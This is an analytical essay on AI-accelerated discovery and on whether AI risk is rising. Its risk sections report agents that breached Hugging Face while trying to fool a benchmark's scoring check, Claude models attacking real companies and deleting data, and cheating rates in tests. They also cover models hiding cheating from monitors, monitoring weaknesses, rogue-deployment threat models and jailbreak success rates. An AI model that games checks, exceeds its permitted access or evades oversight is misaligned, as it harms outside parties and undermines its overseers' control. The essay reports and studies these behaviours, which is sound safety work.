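For METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered all the public records they could find that track discoveries over time, and checked whether any had changed slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the study warns that mistakes probably remain. It counts every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI, so the totals include work by people whom AI only helped, but they can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

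The sharpest change was in cybersecurity. The table shows how many security flaws four organisations published. The fourth column compares the 2026 figure, scaled up to a full year, with the 2025 figure.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers files) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
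| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

The low AI share at Microsoft may only mean that few people recorded how they found a flaw. In July, Microsoft told customers to expect more security updates as AI helps defenders find more problems.

The more severe categories of flaws also grew, though more slowly, so most of the new flaws could still be trivial. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. VulnCheck, a security company, found that the number of published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%. That gap may close, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after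 its publication.

Part of the surge comes from people searching harder for flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing them. Old programs also contain a limited number of flaws, so a much better search tool finds many of them at once and leaves fewer to find until programmers introduce more. The count could therefore fall again even if the models keep improving.

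METR thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but found this hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. METR also checked five lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could help. AI had contributed to solving three of the problems in 2026, too few to establish a trend. Solutions to the hundreds of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős became more frequent, but the rate had already risen in 2024, for reasons METR could not explain.

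The seven records of better algorithms showed no clear change. Stockfish, a free chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 from better software alone, and did not gain faster in 2026. Nobody has beaten the record for compressing a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia since October 2023. An AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

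METR found this puzzling. In January Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used a simple model and very little computing to improve the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried. The puzzle matters for the claim that AI is speeding up its own development, since better algorithms are much of what AI research produces. Laboratories may be keeping their best algorithms secret, but that cannot explain Stockfish, because an AI company has little reason to hide a better chess program. A lack of money might explain it, since volunteers run several of these projects, while OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day. A fairer test would be to spend as much on one of these contests as companies have spent on finding software flaws.

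### Mathematics after August

METR's findings on mathematics were out of date within two months. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 papers on open problems from most areas of the subject. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of all the problems it was given. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, and the paper very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000. For 42% of the papers, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It later withdrew three papers and repaired 14.

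Two other famous problems were solved in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. Three days later, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI followed with its own. This problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same, but there is a fast method for the determinant, and the proofs show that no comparably fast method using only addition and multiplication exists for the permanent. The question dates from the late 1970s, and *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes it as practice for the more famous question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can always find one quickly too.

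In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, AI risk researcher Damon Binder, posting as djbinder (2026), ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in one year. The recent pace, annualized, is 16 times that of the best earlier year and more than 60 times the average. In Binder's longer list of 300 problems, 95 were resolved during 2026, and people working without AI solved only seven of those, according to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

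This is a real acceleration in mathematical results, and the largest documented change outside tests. It is weaker evidence that the models are improving at a rising rate. Suppose 60 of the 100 problems need an ability of between 160 and 170 points on Epoch's index. If the record rises by a steady 14 points a year, it crosses that range in less than nine months, so mathematicians would see almost no AI solutions for years and then 60 within those months. The timing also depends on when a company chooses to run its model on a list of problems and publish the results, as OpenAI did with 372 problems on a single day.

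The count can't keep rising for long, because at the recent pace the remaining 68 problems would last about 13 months. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao worries that people are using up good open problems faster than new ones appear. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas.

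### Why mathematics may run ahead

A system that fails 94% of the time is still very useful if someone can easily pick out the successes. In July Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is that if a set of formulas for turning one list of numbers into another passes a certain test, other formulas of the same kind can always reverse it. To confirm a counterexample, a computer only has to check that the formulas pass the test and that two different inputs give the same output. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the result came out on a Sunday afternoon, and that others had verified it by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

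Proofs are harder to check than counterexamples, but Lean automates much of that work too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* series now includes unsolved problems that come with programs Epoch has written to check proposed answers. Automatic checking also makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. A company can run thousands of attempts at once, without a laboratory, patients or permits.

If a model proposed 1,000 drugs and 60 of them worked, that would be an excellent success rate. But to find those 60, researchers would have to make the compounds, test them in cells and animals, and then run trials in people that take years. Better models would raise the success rate, so fewer trials would fail, but researchers would still have to wait to see how each patient's disease progressed.

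Ease of checking doesn't fully explain AI's success, however. Binder found no support for some people's assumption that AI is mainly good at counterexamples, which are the easiest results to verify. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI is also succeeding at long general proofs, provided a computer can check them.

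Even in mathematics, a correct proof is only part of the work. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that mathematicians also have to understand proofs and explain them clearly, The Decoder reports. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. One of them is a new method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but it beats the standard method by so little that nobody is likely to adopt it soon. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians will find uses for some of the new ideas once they understand them. By that account, the first effect of faster proofs is that more ideas await understanding.

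### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor built a general theory around such queues. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls "AI is normal technology" a description of present AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation for how to treat it. The argument about speed has four premises:

1. A powerful technology passes through separate stages. Engineers invent a method, companies build products on it, and then people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, gives an example. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an application, and persuading law firms to use the tool is adoption.
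2. The stages move at different speeds. A better model can appear within months, but a profession may take much longer to reorganise.
3. Institutions limit the later stages. Regulation, safety requirements and organisational habits slow adoption most where mistakes are costly. In such fields, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay expects AI's use to lag decades behind its abilities.
4. Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage. A model that passes the bar exam has shown little about how useful it will be to a law firm.

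If all four premises are right, AI's abilities could improve twice as fast while society changed hardly any faster. The first and last are hard to dispute. The second is less secure for software that people use over the internet, because a company can put a new model into a chatbot overnight and reach every customer at once. Developers can also bypass slow adopters by using their own models, as OpenAI did when it solved hundreds of math problems without any mathematician having to change how they worked.

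The two have since made clearer what would overturn the theory. In a keynote last July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the theory was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan also compared AI's importance to the industrial revolution's and said that jobs would change radically, though no single lab breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study both recursive self-improvement and the obstacles to using AI well. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and now put more weight on reforming institutions. When people object that AI can't cure diseases quickly because clinical trials take years, the three ask how trials could be faster,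 for example by replacing some with computer simulation.

The normal-technology theory makes an exception for recursive self-improvement. Because it assumes that a runaway process doesn't happen, nobody can use it to show that one won't. The case against a runaway process has to rest on evidence about AI research itself, and Kapoor and colleagues offer some. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents carry out research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

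The theory has critics on both sides. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can. If it will, then on this view human jobs disappear however long adoption takes. The proposed mechanism is that a company pays people to record themselves doing a job, then trains the next model on the recordings. This is a strong objection to any claim that particular jobs are safe forever. It is less informative about timing, because an AI that could do every job in a hospital would still need a licence, and a trial of a drug's five-year effects would still take five years.

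Watters (2026) objects to calling AI normal at all, in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in education. Some people expect far more from AI than Narayanan does but agree with him about today's models. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls it totally wrong to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that people have.

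### What has adoption changed so far?

More than a billion people use AI, about four years after ChatGPT appeared. That number alone doesn't refute the theory of slow adoption, which concerns how long people and organisations take to change how they work. Using a chatbot to draft an email is adoption only in the weakest sense. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Lee Vinsel (2026) writes that people are taking up the technology in "the most normal way imaginable".

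Even people who use AI every day may gain less than they expect. If AI saves a scientist seven hours in a 45-hour week, and the scientist spends all of that time on more of the same work, output rises by about 18%. That would be useful, but far less than a doubling. METR's trial with programmers also showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

AI may also speed up some stages of research more than others. Suppose researchers at a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test them all. With AI, they think of 20 and test 12. Testing is now the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and the backlog grows by eight a month. But the researchers are testing 20% more hypotheses than before, so a growing backlog wouldn't mean that research had stalled. Measuring the gain would require surveying people about how many hypotheses they finished testing.

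Evidence on jobs lags behind the technology because good payroll studies take time. Two studies from 2025 cover the period before agents became common, so they cannot measure how the much stronger agents of late 2026 are affecting employment. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records. It found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, with no measurable change in pay or hours. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used American payroll records. It found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, so an average over all workers may miss the first effects.

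National productivity figures are also slow to show a change, and could show little even if AI had transformed a few occupations. If AI cut the time needed for a tenth of all work by 16%, the economy would save 1.6% of its hours. Spread over three years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year.

Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that developers can choose to build systems that make workers more capable instead of replacing them, and that too much current research aims at replacement. If companies built more systems to help workers, AI could raise productivity a lot with a smaller effect on employment.

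### Which dangers have to wait for adoption?

There is little evidence on ordinary institutions, but most of it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow change. Slow change is more reassuring about harms that require many people or organisations to use AI than about those that require only a few.

| Danger | What it requires | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Most employers reorganise their work around AI | Yes |
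| Officials or doctors rely on AI they can't check | Public bodies and hospitals put it in charge of decisions | Yes |
| A serious cyber or biological attack | One person or group gets a capable model | No |
| Agents escape their developer's control | One company runs capable agents | No |
| One company or state gains overwhelming power | One developer gets far ahead of the others | Only partly |

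For the first two rows, institutional delay adds safety. If employers take 15 years to adopt what a model could do today, governments have that long to change taxes, training and benefits. The last row is mixed because a company would still need factories, customers or an army to turn its lead into power, and those take time to acquire unless the AI can speed up the process.

Agents inside a laboratory can be dangerous before the public has access to the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. AI models can also affect cryptography before they are widely adopted, because a weakness found by one laboratory would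 affect everyone who relies on the broken method.

Slow adoption can increase the danger from a single attacker. Suppose AI helps a software company find and fix a flaw within a day, but its customers take three months to install the update. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was, and AI makes that comparison faster too. With several times as many fixes to install as last year, customers also have more chances to miss one. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect highly capable models to remain widely available, call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. That would mean getting hospitals, utilities and small businesses to install fixes much faster.

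## Is AI becoming more dangerous as it becomes more capable?

A more capable model can do more damage, but it may also make fewer mistakes and follow instructions better. The risk from AI could grow in four ways: a single failure or attack could do more harm, AI systems could misbehave more often, these problems could become harder to notice and stop, or people could have less time to respond. Some of these can improve while others get worse.

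For harm caused by misbehaving agents, a rough formula connects them:

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *s* × *H*

*N* is the number of times people run an agent, *p* is the share of runs in which it misbehaves, *s* is the share of those runs that safeguards fail to stop, and *H* is the average harm from each run they fail to stop. Having less time to respond raises *s* and *H*.

Suppose a company runs ten times as many agents as last year. Its new model misbehaves a quarter as often, but each uncaught failure does twice the damage. Expected harm is then five times as high, even though the model misbehaves less often. If the company had only doubled the number of agents, expected harm would have stayed the same.

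### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted its experiments with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret code called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs, the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag, so many agents had an impossible task.

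Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behavior of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal system. About 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

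The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and wrongly inferred that an automatic check would review their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents then tried to learn how this check worked so they could fool it. About 700 joined an attack that breached Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring and cared less about stealing answers.

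The investigators did not report that the agents had any goal beyond passing the test, but Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whatever the motive. The agents' written reasoning shows they knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical, yet more than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. Together, the agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, which makes the incident a small version of the swarm Amodei warned about.

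The investigation had important limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed little that mattered to their conclusions. The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that made up about 95% of the attackers. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators had to use to analyse the huge volume of records. They warn that the model made errors, often took the attackers' point of view, and might have misled the investigators.

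### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

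| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database |

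Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It now attributes their behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

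The best evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and altered the signs that its targets were real. Clearer signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the targets were real.

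Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. These agents were less organised than OpenAI's, but their recklessness still harmed outsiders. The finding about concealment doesn't extend to every test of these models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these included trying to trick a person into running malicious code.

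### Were these just badly run tests?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos says the OpenAI case is more about containment than about an attacker. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure and argues that the outcomes of such cases still depend on long-established security practices. Developers had told these models to hack something, often with the usual safeguards switched off. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who thinks it is unclear whether the models are escaping on their own.

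Much of this is right. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the tests from the internet as intended. It also calculates that the filters on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth. An ordinary customer asking Claude to fix a spreadsheet faces much less danger than these incidents suggest.

A configuration error explains how a model reached a real company, but it doesn't explain why the model kept attacking. Misconfiguration also can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in the British test of Mythos 5, the testers gave the model internet access on purpose. People who use agents for real work usually have to give them some access to outside systems and will sometimes set them impossible tasks, so a model that behaves well only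 while every barrier holds is still a hazard.

Sceptics have a stronger case about the number of incidents. The public count of Anthropic's cases rose from none to four between July and September, but the early Opus 4.6 incident had taken place in January. The count rose because Anthropic searched for cases, not because Claude's behaviour changed that summer. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts to find any remaining cases.

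Reports from users also can't show that agents are misbehaving more often without a count of how many tasks the agents have done. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 public complaints about agents and rates 121 of them (3.4%) as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and an AI model sorted them into categories. If ten times as many people used agents and each was as likely to complain as before, complaints would rise tenfold even if the agents were no worse.

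### Do stronger models cheat more?

A better way to measure misbehaviour is to give many models the same tasks and count how often each one breaks the rules. The results so far show no simple link between capability and misbehaviour.

The clearest case for the sceptics comes from the security company Gray Swan, which began publishing its own safety tests in December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

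| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models in the world, yet it cheated almost 80 times as often. If a company replaced a model like Flash with one like Astra, its agents could do nearly 80 times as many tasks before total cheating returned to its old level.

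These figures show that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more, but they don't show that capability makes models honest. Differences in how companies train their models may matter far more than capability. Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios, so the estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

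AISI reached a similar conclusion with harder tasks. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in hacking exercises, but stronger models didn't do so more often. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. However, Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. Testers can therefore disagree about whether the same model cheats more than its predecessors.

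Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking tasks with and without warnings against cheating. The strictest warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but made four models cheat more. Comparing cheating rates from year to year therefore requires using the same tasks and wording.

Tests of agents working alone can also greatly underestimate how often agents cheat when they share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

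This resembles what happened on the message board at OpenAI, and it means *p* in the formula can depend on *N*. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding a cheat on its own. Ten agents working separately will probably find none. Among 1,000 agents that can see one another's work, about ten will find one, and the others may copy them. Companies that move from single agents to large teams could therefore see more misbehaviour without any change in the model.

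### Can people still see what the agents are doing?

A low cheating rate is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good results harder to interpret. But according to Forkast, when GPT-5.6 Sol tried to adapt to one external safety test, it often misjudged what the test was measuring.

Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems. The company's pre-release tests had also failed to reveal how serious the problem with Mythos 5 was.

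Asking a model what it did is not a reliable check either. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. They also often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning. AISI could still catch many attempts by combining an AI monitor with human review, but it expects these methods to become less effective as models improve. The extra checking also takes time, and evaluators have less of it when companies release models faster.

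Outside testers have found gaps in how laboratories monitor their own agents. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system, and METR's October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, described several weaknesses. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every RL run and evaluation of its strongest models. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents, but that a new monitor for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

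It is unclear whether oversight is getting weaker overall. Laboratories watch their agents more closely than they did in the spring, but the agents produce far more material than people can read. The Hugging Face investigators depended on AI to read it and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What could people do with these models?

An attacker can use a model to cause harm if it is good at something harmful and complies with the attacker's requests, even if it never misbehaves on its own. The strongest evidence that AI can now do greater harm concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret.

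In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The new standards use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most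 widely used kinds of encryption.

Officials also tried to prevent panic. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes a separate joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay write in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the mixed messages unsettled markets.

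Without the methods, outsiders can't judge how much computing an attack would take or how soon a criminal could carry one out. But two governments have confirmed that something serious exists, and it came from models the public can't yet use. The potential for harm has therefore grown, even though nobody has reported an attack. Some of that harm may be impossible to undo. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and new encryption can't protect copies they have already taken.

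The evidence on persuasion is more mixed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden influence on 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

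The two results are compatible. AI can be very persuasive when someone spends a whole conversation on a subject, but adding arguments to everyday chats seems to have little effect. That counts against the fear that a company could quietly change a country's politics through its chatbot. It is less reassuring about fraud, because a criminal needs only one good conversation with each victim. Neither study shows whether newer models are more persuasive than older ones, so they don't establish that this danger is rising.

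Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a high refusal rate protects less than it seems to when someone can keep trying. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get forbidden help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt succeeded independently at those rates, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon. An attacker who got an answer would still be far from having a weapon, because the answer might be wrong and building the weapon would take materials and laboratory skill.

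### Can defenders use the same abilities?

The companies that found the weaknesses in cryptography could warn governments before anyone was known to have exploited them. Defenders have the same opportunity with ordinary software. In October, Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found.

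A test checks a program only on particular inputs, while a mathematical proof can show that a certain kind of failure won't happen on any input within stated limits. A computer can check the proof. Writing such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of one operating system.

Proofs about software could give defenders a lasting advantage, because even an attacker with a better model can't find a flaw that doesn't exist. But each proof covers only the properties someone chose to state. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of error. It also wouldn't stop someone from using a password left exposed on the internet, which is how the agents first obtained working Hugging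 Face accounts.

So better models help both sides, and the balance depends partly on who gets them first and how quickly organisations install the repaired programs.

### Is there less time to respond?

The Hugging Face attack moved quickly. An agent found working logins on the morning of 10 July, and about 30 hours later another agent was running its own code on the company's servers. By early the next morning, agents had spread much further. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, after most of the leading ones had stopped running.

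OpenAI had an earlier warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the same internal system and the company found that some agents had gained administrator access. It paused several evaluations and replaced the system, which wiped an earlier message board. Experiments resumed on 7 July, and agents were messaging one another again within a day. In this case, OpenAI had little time to act on the warning because it chose to restart so soon, when it could have waited longer.

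Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for a dangerous ability when nobody controls how soon it spreads. Suppose the ability first appears in an unreleased model, and the models available to criminals are 10 ECI points behind. If models improve by 14 points a year, criminals get the ability after about eight and a half months. At 28 points a year, they get it after a little over four months. A defence that takes six months to install would be ready in time at the slower rate but not at the faster one.

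Defenders can sometimes speed up too. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, after expecting it to take several years. But they are two of the richest technology companies and are unlikely to be typical. Hospitals and small suppliers have fewer engineers, and some old equipment can't run the new methods.

### What would show that risk has risen?

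The right measurement of each part of the danger would settle more than another list of incidents, but most of the necessary data don't exist or are private.

| Kind of danger | Evidence of a rise | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Greater possible harm | New models complete attacks that older ones could not, with the same tools and budget | Full results for unreleased models |
| More misbehaviour | A higher rate per task on a fixed, private set of realistic tasks | The number of tasks agents do, and rates for large teams |
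| Weaker oversight | Monitors miss a larger share of failures that testers plant | Repeated outside tests of each laboratory's monitoring |
| Less time | A shorter gap between discovering a dangerous ability and its wide availability, compared with the time defences take | Dates of discovery, and how fast organisations install fixes |

Some evidence from cryptography and from agents' growing skill at hacking supports the first row. The evidence on the second row points the other way for the best-behaved models, at least when they work alone on ordinary tasks. But averages may miss what matters most, because one rare failure by a very capable agent could do more harm than thousands of minor instances of cheating.

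Incident reports could fill some of the gaps if investigators could examine causes. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that outsiders establish whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's remedy would work. The Hugging Face investigation covered none of these questions. METR has since signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with wider access, including to records from outside the periods when they occurred.

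## Are the warnings hype?

People who call the warnings of September 2026 hype may mean that the warnings are false, that they benefit the people who give them, or that they distract from harm AI is already doing. These charges need different evidence, because a warning can be true or false whether or not the person giving it benefits.

### What the critics say

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make the broadest charge of hype in *The AI Con* (2025). They treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for a mix of different technologies, and describe chatbots as machines that produce text without understanding it. In their view, people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world both overestimate its power.

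In 2024 Ed Zitron, a publicist who writes a popular newsletter about the technology industry, called generative AI "a dead-end technology that has peaked" (quoted in Bregman, 2026, *Yes, you should panic about AI*). His claim is easier to test. Gary Marcus rejects the forecast of extinction but denies much less than Zitron does.

In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) objects to the forecasting itself. She asks where a figure such as a 10% chance of human extinction comes from, and whether anyone has data behind it. Nobody has the kind of data that an insurer has on house fires. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who takes the danger seriously, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one.

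The evidence for faster progress has refuted Zitron's claim. It doesn't refute Bender and Hanna's argument, because whether a machine understands text is a separate question from how fast its abilities grow. But an agent that breaks into a company's servers harms the company whether or not it understands text. The critics are right that the percentages given for the risk of extinction are personal judgements, but an estimate of zero is also a personal judgement.

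### What did Anthropic stand to gain?

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, less than ten weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. The company and some of its shareholders had sold $81 billion of stock at $83 a share, valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that this was the largest such offering on record and that the price was above the $70 to $78 the company had planned.

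Warnings can help sell shares by advertising the technology's power, which Seymour criticizes as "criti-hype". A reputation for caution also helps a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond similarly.

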